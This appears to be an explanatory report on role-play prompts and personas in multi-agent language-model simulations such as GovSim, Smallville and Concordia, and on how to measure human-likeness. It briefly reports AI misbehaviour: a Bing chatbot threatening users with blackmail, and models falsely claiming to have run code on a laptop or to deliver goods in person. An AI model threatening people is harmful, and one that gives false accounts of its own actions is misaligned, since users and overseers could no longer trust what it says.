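# Role-play prompts in multi-agent simulations with language models, and whether they make agents behave like people

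## What is a role-play simulation, and when is behaviour human-like?

A role-play simulation is a computer experiment in which several agents, each run by a language model, interact while playing characters. The characters are usually people, with a name, an occupation and some personal history. Researchers use these simulations to study cooperation, bargaining, the spread of rumours and other social processes. The method comes from agent-based simulation, in which a programmer gives many simple artificial individuals rules of behaviour and observes what the population does as they interact. Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell popularised that approach in 1996 with an artificial society in which a few such rules produced migration, combat and the spread of disease. In a role-play simulation, a prose description of a person replaces the rules, and the language model generates the behaviour.

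One standard task is fishing from a shared lake. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a version called GovSim in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Each agent reads that it is a fisherman, such as John, who fishes every month alongside Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Every fisherman chooses a catch between 0 and 100 tons and earns a thousand dollars per ton. The fish left at the end of the month double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If each of the five takes 10 tons a month, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100 every time, and each fisherman lands 120 tons over the twelve-month run. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, no fish are left to reproduce, and each lands only 20 tons in the whole run.

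Piatti and colleagues tested models that were told they were fishermen sharing a lake, but they motivate their work with the prospect of AI systems making such decisions themselves. A prompt closer to that prospect would keep all the numbers, including the rewards, and tell the model that it is an AI agent managing a company's catch quota, with four other AI agents drawing on the same lake. The question is whether the results from the fisherman prompt also apply to this one.

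GovSim partly tests the effect of the role by using the same arithmetic in three stories, about fishermen on a lake, shepherds on a common pasture and factory owners on a river. With GPT-4-turbo, the lake survived all twelve months in all five runs, while the pasture lasted two months in every run. With Claude 3 Opus, the pasture survived in four of five runs and the lake in three. Both models date from early 2024. The pasture also demands more reasoning, since the agent has to convert sheep into grass, and Piatti and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason for the weaker results outside the fishery. The gap therefore does not isolate the effect of the role, but it is large for a change that leaves the regeneration rule untouched. A framing effect is a difference in measured behaviour between two prompts that describe the same task and incentives in different terms. Researchers still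 cast agents as fishermen, and *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does so with GPT-4.1 and three other models.

### From language model to agent

A language model predicts how a text continues. Its developer first trains it on an enormous body of text, most of it by human writers. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author, because continuing a story or a forum thread requires some grasp of how the people in it think and act. In post-training, the developer gives the model dialogues between a user and a character named the Assistant, and adjusts the model until the Assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate. The result is the familiar chatbot, which answers as this character, the Assistant persona, unless someone assigns it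 another role.

Researchers assign a role mostly through the system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the conversation and applies to all of it. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) includes one that reads "You are a helpful assistant" and another that asks the model to "act as a human decision maker". GovSim adds names, dates and a list of memories, and some simulations add a full biography and a memory that the agent consults and revises. In this report, role-play framing means everything in a prompt and a simulation that presents an agent as a character. A persona is the part of this framing that describes one character's identity, traits or motives. Researchers test a persona's effect by comparing it with a control prompt, which contains the same task and information without the persona.

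The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and adapts. A language model only returns text, so to act as an agent it needs a harness, the code that assembles each prompt, reads the answer and keeps track of the state of the world. In GovSim, the harness subtracts the catch from the lake's stock and writes the new stock into the next month's prompt.

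### The games

Much of the evidence on human-likeness comes from a few games that economists have long played with volunteers.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker form, in which a player earns 7 points for mutual cooperation, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 otherwise. A player who faces a defector therefore loses nothing by cooperating.

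The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each player receives tokens and privately decides how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. With four players and a pot that doubles, each token contributed returns half a token to its owner and two tokens to the group as a whole. When people play repeatedly, contributions tend to decline because contributors see free-riders earning more, as *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) notes. The lake is an example of a related type, the common-pool resource game, in which players take from a shared stock and what they leave determines how much there is next time. In the version used in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), one round in which everybody defects permanently destroys a full stock.

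In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and makes the game's only decision, which is how much to give the other player. Since the recipient cannot retaliate, any gift reflects generosity, a sense of fairness or some other non-strategic motive.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player could gain by changing only their own choice. In a single round of the standard prisoner's dilemma, both players defect in equilibrium. In a single public goods round like the one above, they contribute nothing, and a dictator who cares only about money keeps everything. Some games have more than one equilibrium. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, it is also an equilibrium for one player to cooperate while the other defects. Repetition adds further equilibria when the players do not know which round will be the last. Fishermen can sustain restraint because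 each expects overfishing today to lead to overfishing tomorrow. Even a purely selfish fisherman has reason not to empty the lake if he cares about his catch over the whole year.

### What the simulations are for

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulation studies, distinguishes four aims. Some researchers want stand-ins for people. They might use the fishermen to predict whether real crews hold back once everyone's catch becomes public, and the prediction is useful only if the agents respond as crews would. Others ask whether human social behaviour, such as a norm of fair shares, arises in language models on its own. That is a question about the models, although human behaviour defines what to look for. An engineer may just want a system that shows a set behaviour, such as a village that overfishes in a training exercise, and can tell the agents in the prompt to be greedy.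 Other studies describe societies of AI agents as such, whatever those societies do.

A prompt that suits one of these aims can invalidate a study with another. *The PIMMUR Principles* gives the example of a public goods game in which most agents are prompted to be highly selfish. That prompt is acceptable in a study of how selfish individuals play, but it determines the result in advance if the study is meant to measure how much agents contribute in general.

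A paper can have more than one aim. Piatti and colleagues present GovSim as a benchmark of how well AI agents cooperate, and also as a possible platform for testing theories of human psychology and economic behaviour. The fisherman role is only a convenience for the benchmark, and it is reasonable to ask whether it distorts the result. But to test theories about people, the agents playing fishermen have to behave like people. GovSim's measures (survival, total gain, efficiency, equality and over-use of the resource) cannot establish whether they do, because none of them compares agents with people.

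### Three yardsticks

In this report, behaviour is human-like to the extent that its average, spread and change over time are close to those measured in people doing the same task. This comparison is easy to confuse with two others. One is with payoff-aligned behaviour, which is a best response to the rewards stated in the game. The other is with the model's default behaviour, which is what it does under the control prompt.

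The three differ in the dictator game. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis by Christoph Engel in which people gave away about 28% of the money on average. The payoff-aligned choice is to give nothing. Einwiller and colleagues ran the game with eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and most tended toward an even split. When models departed from an even split, they usually gave away more than half, except for a small Qwen model.

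A model's default behaviour depends on the exact wording of the prompt, so it is a less solid reference point than it sounds. In that experiment, short system prompts changed little, but a longer one from DeepSeek's own product made several models markedly more generous. Gemini also gave more when the currency was written as "BTC" than as "Bitcoin".

A role-play prompt can move a model away from its default behaviour without making it behave more like people. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) reviews experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People almost never accept offers below a tenth of the sum. When Mei and colleagues asked models to act as a mathematician, the models accepted as little as $1 out of $100. Accepting $1 earns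 more than rejecting it, so the persona moved the models closer to maximising their payoff and further from how human recipients behave in general. When asked to act as a legislator, the models demanded $50 in most cases. Both responses may be role-consistent, meaning they fit a common image of the role, but only data from real mathematicians could show whether they would accept $1.

### Measuring a shift toward humans

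A simple formula keeps these movements apart:

shift toward humans = distance(control, human) − distance(role-play, human)

A positive value means that the role-play prompt brought the agents closer to people. For example, in a dictator game with invented numbers, people give 28% on average, while agents give 50% under the control prompt and 40% under the role-play prompt. The agents' distance from the human average falls from 22 points to 12, so the shift toward humans is 10 points. The table adds three more invented results for the role-play prompt. Its last column uses the same formula but replaces the human average with the payoff-aligned gift of 0%.

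| Gift under role-play prompt | Size of framing effect | Distance from people | Shift toward humans | Shift toward payoff-aligned play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | 12 | +10 | +10 |
| 6% | 44 | 22 | 0 | +44 |
| 0% | 50 | 28 | −6 | +50 |
| 60% | 10 | 32 | −10 | −10 |

When agents give 6%, the prompt has changed their behaviour greatly, but they are exactly as far from the human average as before, now below it instead of above it. The 40% result is ambiguous. Because the human average lies between the default and the payoff-aligned gift, a fall from 50% to 40% could equally be a step toward human behaviour or toward self-interest. To tell these apart, a researcher needs another task where human and payoff-aligned play lie on opposite sides of the default.

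The size of a shift also depends on how much distance there was to close. Liang describes a related measure, completeness, which Fudenberg and colleagues devised for economic models. It divides the error that a model removes by the error that any model could remove:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

In the first row of the table, the baseline error is 22 points and the role-play error is 12. The best achievable error is above zero, since even two groups of people would differ a little. If they differed by 2 points, the role-play prompt would have closed half the gap between the baseline and the best achievable error (10 of 20 points).

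### When averages match and people do not

The calculations above compare averages, but two groups can have the same average and still behave very differently. In another invented example, 44 of 100 people give nothing and 56 give half, so their average gift is 28%. If 100 agents each give exactly 28%, the distance between the averages is zero, although no agent has done what any person did. A stricter distance is the average gap between people and agents after both groups are ranked by gift and paired in order. By that measure, the agents are 24.6 points from the people. Agents that all give 50% would be only 22 points away, because they match the 56 people who gave half. A role-play prompt that moved every agent from 50% to 28% would therefore score a shift of +22 on averages and −2.6 on the whole distribution.

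Real data show the same problem in milder form. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues placed agents in a networked prisoner's dilemma that human volunteers had already played, and recorded the share of rounds in which each player cooperated. On a regular grid, people cooperated 36.8% of the time, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 17 points. The agents cooperated 29.1% of the time, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points. When the grid's connections were reshuffled every round, the standard deviation was 20.9 points for people and 4.7 for agents. The averages are roughly similar partly because the team picked Llama 4 out of nine models for its closeness to the human data. But on a network with a few highly connected players, the spreads also nearly matched, at 15.8 and 14.8 points.

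Other games give similar results. In the trust game, a sender passes points to a partner, who may return some. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) found no significant difference between people and three older chatbots in the opening transfers of a one-shot game, but the standard deviation among people was twice that of each chatbot. Because people vary this much, a difference in averages is harder to detect, so failing to find one is weak evidence that the chatbots behave like people. *General Social Agents* (2025) replicated six dictator games with two options each. People split fairly evenly in all but one, while the baseline agents strongly favoured the same option in nearly every game.

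Some measures of human-likeness reward this uniformity. Liang reports that Mei and colleagues measured how probable a model's answer would be among human answers, and found that across games a random model answer was on average more probable than a random human one. Liang points out that a model that always gave the most common human answer would get the best possible score. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much probability a model gives to each response a person actually made, so a model that is certain of the most common answer scores badly whenever someone answered differently. The study used transcripts from about 208,000 participants in psychological experiments. Post-trained models predicted people worse than their base models in almost every direct comparison, though the average effect was small (0.11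 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions). Narrower answers do not fully explain the loss, because the post-trained models were also less accurate at identifying people's most likely response, which narrowing alone should not cause.

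## How is a generative-agent simulation built?

A fisherman in GovSim has a name, a job and a short list of memories, while other simulations give their characters a family, a home and a working day. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) introduced the design that many of these simulations follow. A generative agent is a language-model agent with a persona, a stored memory, and routines for reflecting and planning. Park and colleagues placed 25 of these agents in Smallville, a small town in the style of the computer game The Sims, with houses, a college dormitory, a café, a bar, a park and several shops. Every agent ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, which also powered ChatGPT at the time. Simulating two days took several real days and cost thousands of dollars.

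### From biography to daily plan

John Lin, one of the 25 agents, works at the pharmacy counter. His starting description is a single paragraph by the researchers, which introduces him as a shopkeeper "who loves to help people". Most of the other statements are about his relationships. His wife Mei is a college professor and his son Eddy studies music theory. He loves his family very much, thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is kind, and knows of two other neighbours but has not met them. Semicolons separate the statements, and the harness stores each one as a memory before the simulation starts.

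Many later prompts open with a summary of the character, which the harness updates periodically. To do this, the harness searches the agent's memories for his core characteristics, his current occupation and his feelings about his recent progress in life. The language model condenses the results, and the harness adds the agent's name, age and a list of traits, such as "friendly, outgoing, hospitable" for Eddy. The summary can change as new memories accumulate, but the search is always based on the assumption that the agent has a core character and feelings about how life is going.

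The same summary goes into the prompt for the day's plan. Eddy's prompt also contains an account of his previous day, from his morning routine at 7 a.m. to getting ready for bed around 10 p.m. It ends with the date and the beginning of a numbered list, which the model completes with five to eight entries, such as going to classes at 10, composing from 1 to 5, having dinner at 5:30 and being in bed by 11. The model then divides these entries into hours, and the hours into steps of 5 to 15 minutes, such as eating a granola bar at 4 p.m. and taking a short walk at 4:05. The agent may change his plans, so the harness saves computation by requesting these details only for the near future.

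Park and colleagues added planning because without it, agents' actions made sense individually but not as a full day's behavior. When prompted every half hour for the student Klaus Mueller's next action, the model sends him to lunch at 12, 12:30 and 1. A plan prevents this by giving him a daily schedule like a person's. The schedule is based partly on what the model learned in training about how students live and partly on the previous day's schedule, which is included in the prompt, so a routine from the first day tends to carry over to the next.

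### What John remembers

On the day that Park and colleagues describe, John gets up at 7, brushes his teeth, showers, eats breakfast and checks the news. (They point out that such verbs are shorthand and do not imply human-like agency.) At each time step, a server sends John's agent a description of the people and objects within his visual range. Each description becomes an observation in the memory stream, a list of English sentences, each with the times when the harness stored and last retrieved it. The stream also records John's own actions. At 8 o'clock, Eddy tells John about a composition due this week. After Eddy leaves, Mei asks John about Eddy, and John can answer because the harness finds the earlier conversation and puts it into the prompt.

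The whole stream would not fit into a prompt, and irrelevant memories can distract the model. The harness therefore gives every memory a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The harness multiplies a memory's recency score by 0.995 for every simulated hour since it last retrieved that memory. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the memory enters the stream. The rating prompt describes 1 as purely mundane, like brushing one's teeth, and 10 as extremely poignant, like a break-up or a college acceptance. The model rates cleaning a room a 2 and asking a crush out on a date an 8. For relevance, a language model turns the memory and the current situation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the harness calculates the lists' cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction.

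The harness rescales each of the three values to between 0 and 1, then adds them. The formula allows different weights, but Park and colleagues set them all to 1. The harness then puts the highest-scoring memories into the prompt until it is full.

Suppose that John sees Eddy in the garden and the prompt has room for only one memory. Memory A is that John has just closed the shop, and memory B is that Eddy has a composition due. The scores are invented:

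| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: John closed the shop | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| B: Eddy has a composition due | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

The harness retrieves B, although it is older, and John has something to ask his son about.

Recency decays slowly. After 48 hours without use, a memory keeps 79% of its original recency, and it takes almost six days to fall to half. The scores are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1, however narrow their original range, so even in a two-day simulation the longest-unused memory gets 0 and the most recently used gets 1. Retrieving a memory restores its recency and makes it easier to retrieve again, much as people remember better what they have recently recalled.

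The harness also keeps a running total of the importance ratings of recent events, and when the total exceeds 150 (after 19 events rated 8, for example), the agent reflects. In practice the agents reflected two or three times a day. The model first receives the 100 latest entries in the stream and proposes three general questions it could answer from them. The harness retrieves memories for each question, and the model draws five conclusions from them, citing the entries that support each one. The harness adds the conclusions to the stream, where later reflections can build on them.

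Reflection changed how the agent Klaus Mueller answered when a user asked which acquaintance he would choose to spend an hour with. With observations alone, he picked Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour whom he met often but only in passing. He picked Maria once reflections were added, because his memory stream then contained the conclusions that he was passionate about research and that she shared this interest. The topics of passion and friendship came from the model, which generated questions such as what Klaus was passionate about and what his relationship with Maria was. Neither topic appears in the instruction for reflection.

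### Reactions and conversations

In another of the paper's examples, John is home early at 4:56 p.m. on 13 February and sees Eddy taking a short walk. The harness searches John's memory for his relationship with Eddy and what Eddy is doing, and has the model summarise the results. It then prompts the model to decide whether John should react and, if so, what an "appropriate reaction" would be. The model's output suggests asking Eddy about the composition. The harness has the model rewrite John's plan from that minute onward and then write his opening line. Eddy's agent receives the line as a new observation and repeats the same steps using Eddy's memories. The two take turns until one of them ends the conversation.

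The harness also turns the sentences of a plan into movements. It asks the model to choose an area the agent knows, then a room or other part of that area, then an object. The server moves the character there. If the action involves an object, the model describes the object's new state, so making an espresso changes the coffee machine from "off" to "brewing coffee". A user can also intervene in ordinary language. When a user, speaking as John's "inner voice", told him to run for office, John decided to run and told his wife and son.

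The seed biography made John a loving father, and the summary of Eddy's memories describes John as caring, so his interest in Eddy's homework is less spontaneous than it looks. The best-known episode in Smallville also combines what the researchers supplied with what the agents generated. The researchers made Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the café, want to hold a Valentine's Day party, and gave Maria a crush on Klaus. The agents then produced the invitations and decorations, and Maria asked Klaus to come with her. No programmer scripted these steps, but they are what one would expect in a story that begins with a party and a secret crush.

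### What the judges rated

To test the design, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents at the end of two simulated days. For example, they asked the agents to introduce themselves, say who was running for mayor, and explain what they would be doing at 10 the next morning or what they would do if their breakfast was burning. They recruited 100 judges through Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants. Each judge watched a replay of one agent's life, with access to its memory stream, and then ranked five sets of answers by how believable they were.

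The full agent gave one set of answers. Three more sets came from ablated versions, in which the researchers had cut off access to some or all of the memory stream. Crowdworkers, a different one for each agent, watched the same replay and gave the fifth set in character. Park and colleagues converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a method the gaming service Xbox Live uses to rank players.

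| Source of the answers | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| Full agent | 29.89 |
| Agent without reflections | 26.88 |
| Agent without reflections and plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| Agent without observations, reflections and plans | 21.21 |

All differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the agent without any memory. Access to observations made the largest difference (4.4 points), followed by reflections (3.0) and plans (1.2), though these gaps may depend on the order in which the researchers removed the parts. All versions answered from memories that the full agent had collected, so the experiment shows how each part affects interview answers, but not how an agent without that part would have spent the two days.

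Park and colleagues also report that the full agent beat the version without memory by eight standard deviations. In TrueSkill, the standard deviation measures uncertainty about a rating and shrinks as more rankings come in, so the figure does not mean that the judges agreed almost unanimously, or that the answers were eight times further apart than human answers usually are.

Believability is an observer's judgement, and it differs from human-likeness as this report uses the term. No group of people lived through John's day or answered the questions about their own lives, so neither distance in the formula for a shift toward humans can be calculated. The crowdworkers' answers cannot replace this missing data, because the crowdworkers were imitating a fictional character based on a replay and served only as a check on basic competence. Judges who could see the memory stream may also have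 favoured answers that matched it closely, which a program with direct access to the stream can produce more easily.

The idea of a believable agent comes from animation and games, and Park and colleagues compare their agents to animated Disney characters. Such a character can convince viewers by acting exactly as they expect a kindly pharmacist to act. An agent can therefore be rated highly for believability when its behaviour fits the role but differs from that of real pharmacists.

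They also measured changes across the whole town. The number of agents who knew that Sam Moore was running for mayor rose from one to eight, and the number who knew about the party rose from one to thirteen. Of the 300 possible pairs of agents, the share who knew each other rose from 16.7% to 74%. The researchers searched the memory streams for the conversations behind the agents' claims and found that 1.3% of the answers about acquaintances were invented. Five of the twelve invited agents came to the party. Of the other seven, three said they had a conflicting commitment, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to attend. These results show that information can travel through conversations between agents and affect what they do later. The study had no data from a comparable human town, so the results do not show whether information travels at a human speed or whether people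 would have become acquainted so quickly.

The failures are informative because Park and colleagues identified them by comparing the agents' behaviour with ordinary human life. Some agents had lunch at the bar, which the researchers had intended for evenings. Others walked into an occupied single-person bathroom, or into shops after closing time. The researchers proposed writing more norms into the environment, for instance by calling the room a "one-person bathroom". Another agent said that her neighbour Adam Smith, an economist, had written *The Wealth of Nations*. This claim was not in her memory stream but came from the model's training data, evidently triggered by the neighbour's name.

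The agents were also too polite. Mei greeted her husband formally and ended their conversations by saying it had been good talking to him. Isabella rarely turned down suggestions for her party, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event, and later said she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, a part of post-training, caused this. If they are right, the personas left the Assistant's habits in place, and some of the cooperation in Smallville came from the chat model rather than the characters.

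### Concordia: a game master and three questions

Much of the software behind Smallville was built for that one town. In *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) presented Concordia, a general-purpose Google DeepMind software library for such simulations. They took its basic arrangement from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons, where players say what their characters attempt and a game master tells them what happens.

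In Concordia, the game master is a special agent that combines a language model with ordinary code. If an agent named John tries to buy goods for $50, the game master checks how much money he has, decides whether the purchase succeeds, updates his balance and determines who notices. Money here is a grounded variable, meaning the program tracks its exact value, as it could for votes or the number of fish in a lake. The game master also settles conflicts, such as two agents trying to buy the last item in a shop. The researcher decides how much to leave to the language model and how much to fix in code.

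The agents consist of components, each of which maintains a short text about one aspect of the agent. One component may describe the current situation, another the agent's plan and a third its identity. A hunger component could count the calories the agent has eaten and how long ago it ate them. Concordia keeps long-term memories in a store based on Smallville's, from which the components draw what they need. Vezhnevets and colleagues describe the cycle with two formulas, given here in slightly simplified notation:

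action(t) ~ p( · | f(z(t)) )

zᵢ(t+1) ~ p( · | fᵢ(z(t), m(t)) )

Here z(t) is the texts of all components at time t, zᵢ is the text of a single component, and m(t) is the long-term memory. The functions f and fᵢ arrange this material into a prompt, p is the language model's probability distribution over possible continuations, and ~ means that the program draws one of them. The first formula produces an action from the current texts, and the second revises each text using memory. Neither formula includes a reward or a measure of how much the agent likes an outcome.

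Something else has to guide the choice, and Vezhnevets and colleagues use an account from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen. On this account, people generally act as if they had asked themselves what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. In one of Concordia's demonstrations, four friends are snowed in at a pub, and two of them are in a dispute over a crashed car. The agents' only components are for these three questions.

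March and Olsen call this way of deciding the logic of appropriateness. They contrast it with the logic of consequences, under which a person compares the results of different actions. At the fishing lake, a fisherman using the logic of consequences would estimate how his catch affects the stock and his income over the year, while one using the logic of appropriateness would ask what a fisherman like him does when he shares a lake with four others. An agent built to use the logic of appropriateness will almost certainly act in keeping with its role, because its prompt contains that instruction. Whether it also acts like a real fisherman depends on what the language model has learned about fishermen.

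Vezhnevets and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis that such answers are realistic. They warn that language models may contain stereotypes of human groups, so that researchers inadvertently study the stereotype, and they consider new measurements of real people the best test of a simulation's predictions. Concordia can also generate a character's backstory from an age, a gender and a set of personality traits, and then expand it into formative memories from different ages. When the 2023 paper appeared, Vezhnevets and colleagues had not yet tested whether the resulting agents showed their assigned traits.

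*Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that makes these choices easier to change. The agents and the game master are all entities, which are little more than named containers for components. An entity can have many context components, which supply information, but only one acting component, which decides what the entity does. A researcher can therefore change how an agent decides without changing its memory or information. An entity can also be a company, a court or a government agency, with accounts or procedures in place of a personality.

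Most users will start from prefabs, ready-made sets of components that they can copy and adjust. The United Nations University (UNU) has also built a tool that lets people set up Concordia simulations by filling in forms. UNU reports that standard examples with two to four agents otherwise need 1,100 to 1,300 lines of Python. The tool greatly reduces the coding, but researchers who accept the defaults also accept their designers' assumptions about people.

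The 2025 paper distinguishes several aims, including those of a dramatist, who wants a good story, and a simulationist, who wants a faithful model of some real process. The judges of Smallville applied a standard close to the dramatist's. Some simulationists have since used Smallville's memory design, but believability is not enough for their work.

### A memory that dwells on bad experiences

A case study in the textbook by van Duijn and colleagues builds a human memory bias into the retrieval formula, whereas agents' human traits have so far come mainly from biographies and prompts. Students run a small version of Smallville with three characters in a café. Dolores and Maeve are baristas with matching personalities, and Bernard is their moody and sometimes confrontational manager. Maeve has the standard memory, while Dolores has one that favours negative events, based on the psychological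 finding that people remember insults longer than compliments.

The harness assesses the emotional valence of each new memory, meaning how positive or negative it is. The strength of the emotion, on a scale from 0 to 1, then enters the score as a fourth term, and for negative memories the harness multiplies it by 1.5:

score = recency + relevance + importance + valence

Suppose Bernard praises Dolores in the morning and criticises her later, and both memories have the same recency (0.5), relevance (0.6) and importance (0.6). In the standard version, both score 1.7. In the version that counts emotion, if both events have an emotional strength of 0.8, the praise scores 2.5 and the criticism 2.9. If the prompt has room for only one memory, it will include the criticism when Dolores meets her next customer. If recency counts from the last retrieval, as in the original design, retrieving the criticism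 also makes it recent again, which gives it a further advantage next time.

According to the textbook, the agent also gives negative memories a higher importance rating when it stores them. Since importance ratings trigger reflection, Dolores would reflect sooner after a bad shift, and more of the memories she reflects on would come from that shift.

Van Duijn and colleagues report that the change measurably shifts behaviour over time, and warn that one word in a personality description can change how an agent acts, but they give no figures for either claim. A firm conclusion about the change would also require repeated runs. Dolores and Maeve work in the same room, so Dolores's mood can affect Maeve, and in a single run the two could diverge by chance. Running the café simulation many times, and sometimes giving the modified memory to Maeve, would separate the effect of the memory from these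 other explanations.

Even without measurements, the case study illustrates a problem with experimental controls. Dolores and Maeve have matching personas but differ in code that neither prompt mentions. Deleting both biographies would produce a control prompt in the usual sense, but Dolores would still dwell on bad experiences in a way modelled on people. Van Duijn and colleagues note that the standard memory's criteria of recency, relevance and importance are also loosely inspired by human memory. The importance scale runs from making the bed to a break-up. An AI agent that manages a catch quota might have more use for a scale with the collapse of the fish stock at the top.

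### Human assumptions in each component

The table below lists these assumptions with a possible replacement for each. Some replacements are already available. Concordia's designers mention a component for a rational actor, and its entities don't have to be people. Others only require leaving something out, such as keeping a plain action log instead of reflective memory. A replacement can introduce its own assumption, since an agent that compares payoffs is no more neutral than one that follows a role. Every version also still runs on a language model trained on human writing, and no change to the harness can alter that.

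| Component | Assumption about people | Version without it |
|---|---|---|
| Seed biography | People have a personal history, a job, and ties to family and friends | A description of the task, the agent's permissions and the information it has |
| Character summary | Character is stable, and people have feelings about their progress in life | The current goal, its limits and the state of the task |
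| Homes, meals and a hunger component | People have bodily needs | Only the resources that the task uses, such as a budget or a catch quota |
| Daily plan | Life follows a cycle of waking, working, eating and sleeping | Steps that begin when something in the task changes |
| Importance rating | Events matter as much as people would find them poignant | A fixed rule, such as the size of the effect on the fish stock |
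| Recency score | Memories fade unless people recall them | The complete log, or a fixed number of recent entries |
| Reflection | People form general ideas about themselves and others | A plain log of actions and results |
| Valence term | Bad experiences weigh more than good ones | No valence term |
| Reactions and dialogue | Social ties and manners determine when people speak and what they say | Messages about the task in a fixed format |
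| March and Olsen's three questions | People do what suits their role and situation | An acting component that compares the stated payoffs |
| Game master run by a language model | Events follow common sense about everyday human life | Coded rules for the results of every action |

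## Why does a role prompt change what a model does?

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word:

P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₙ)

The program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Suppose a prompt introduces John, who has fished the same lake for years, and stops just before he names his catch. The model gives high probability to whatever would usually follow such an introduction in human writing. If a researcher deletes the description of John but keeps the detail about the 100 tons of fish, the model has a different text to continue, so the probabilities of a 10-ton and a 20-ton catch can change even though the arithmetic is the same.

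### Many characters at once

*Role-Play with Large Language Models*, which Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds published in *Nature* in November 2023, bases a general account of chatbots on this mechanism. Its idea of a model as a simulator of characters comes from a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, and the paper brought that idea to a wider scientific audience.

Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot conversation as a script that the model continues. A hidden opening describes the chatbot's part and often includes sample dialogue. The program adds the user's words, and the model writes a plausible reply from someone who fits the description. The conversation then adds to the original description and can override it. In February 2023, after Microsoft built GPT-4 into its Bing search engine, users reported that the chatbot threatened them with blackmail or declared its love. Shanahan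 and colleagues point out that the training texts contain many stories about rejected lovers and about rogue AI systems that attack people to protect themselves, so a conversation that resembles such a story can lead the model to play that part.

Unlike an actor, the model does not settle on a character in advance. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot without hidden notes only produces answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers. They likewise describe the character as a "superposition", a probability distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far.

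John Lin, a simulated person in Smallville, has a one-paragraph biography that would fit many pharmacists, so two runs can give him different political views or a different childhood. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) argues that the researcher has described a group of people and drawn two of its members, so the difference is not an error by the model. To keep a new detail fixed, the harness has to add it to every later prompt. Smallville's harness adds it only when it retrieves the right memory from the memory stream.

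Kang and colleagues express the idea as a formula:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here c is the text so far, u is the next utterance, and z is the state of the speaker, including traits, beliefs and goals. The formula averages the probability of u over every possible speaker, weighting each by how likely that speaker is given the text. Suppose there are only two kinds of fisherman. Careful ones take 10 tons with probability 0.9, and greedy ones with probability 0.1. If the prompt leaves both kinds equally likely, the model takes 10 tons with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%. A biography that makes a careful fisherman 80% likely raises this to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. Over many runs, some of the fishermen will still be greedy, as in a real population.

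Shanahan and colleagues focus on the base model, before it is trained as a chatbot. They offer their account as a useful way to talk about the model, and take no position on whether the network contains anything that corresponds to a character.

### The human material in the Assistant

Nearly all simulations use chat models, which already have a default character, the Assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, post-training forms the Assistant by selecting and refining a character from those the model learned in pretraining, which include real people, fictional characters and AI systems. On this view, even agents without assigned personas are modelled partly on people.

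Marks and his co-authors draw some of their evidence from chatbots that describe themselves as human. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It is hard to see why any developer would have rewarded such claims. A weaker example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. Articles about evolution often use these phrases, so a model could repeat them without representing a human speaker. Anthropic, where Marks and his co-authors work, also trains Claude to be warm and conversational, so part of the resemblance to people is deliberate.

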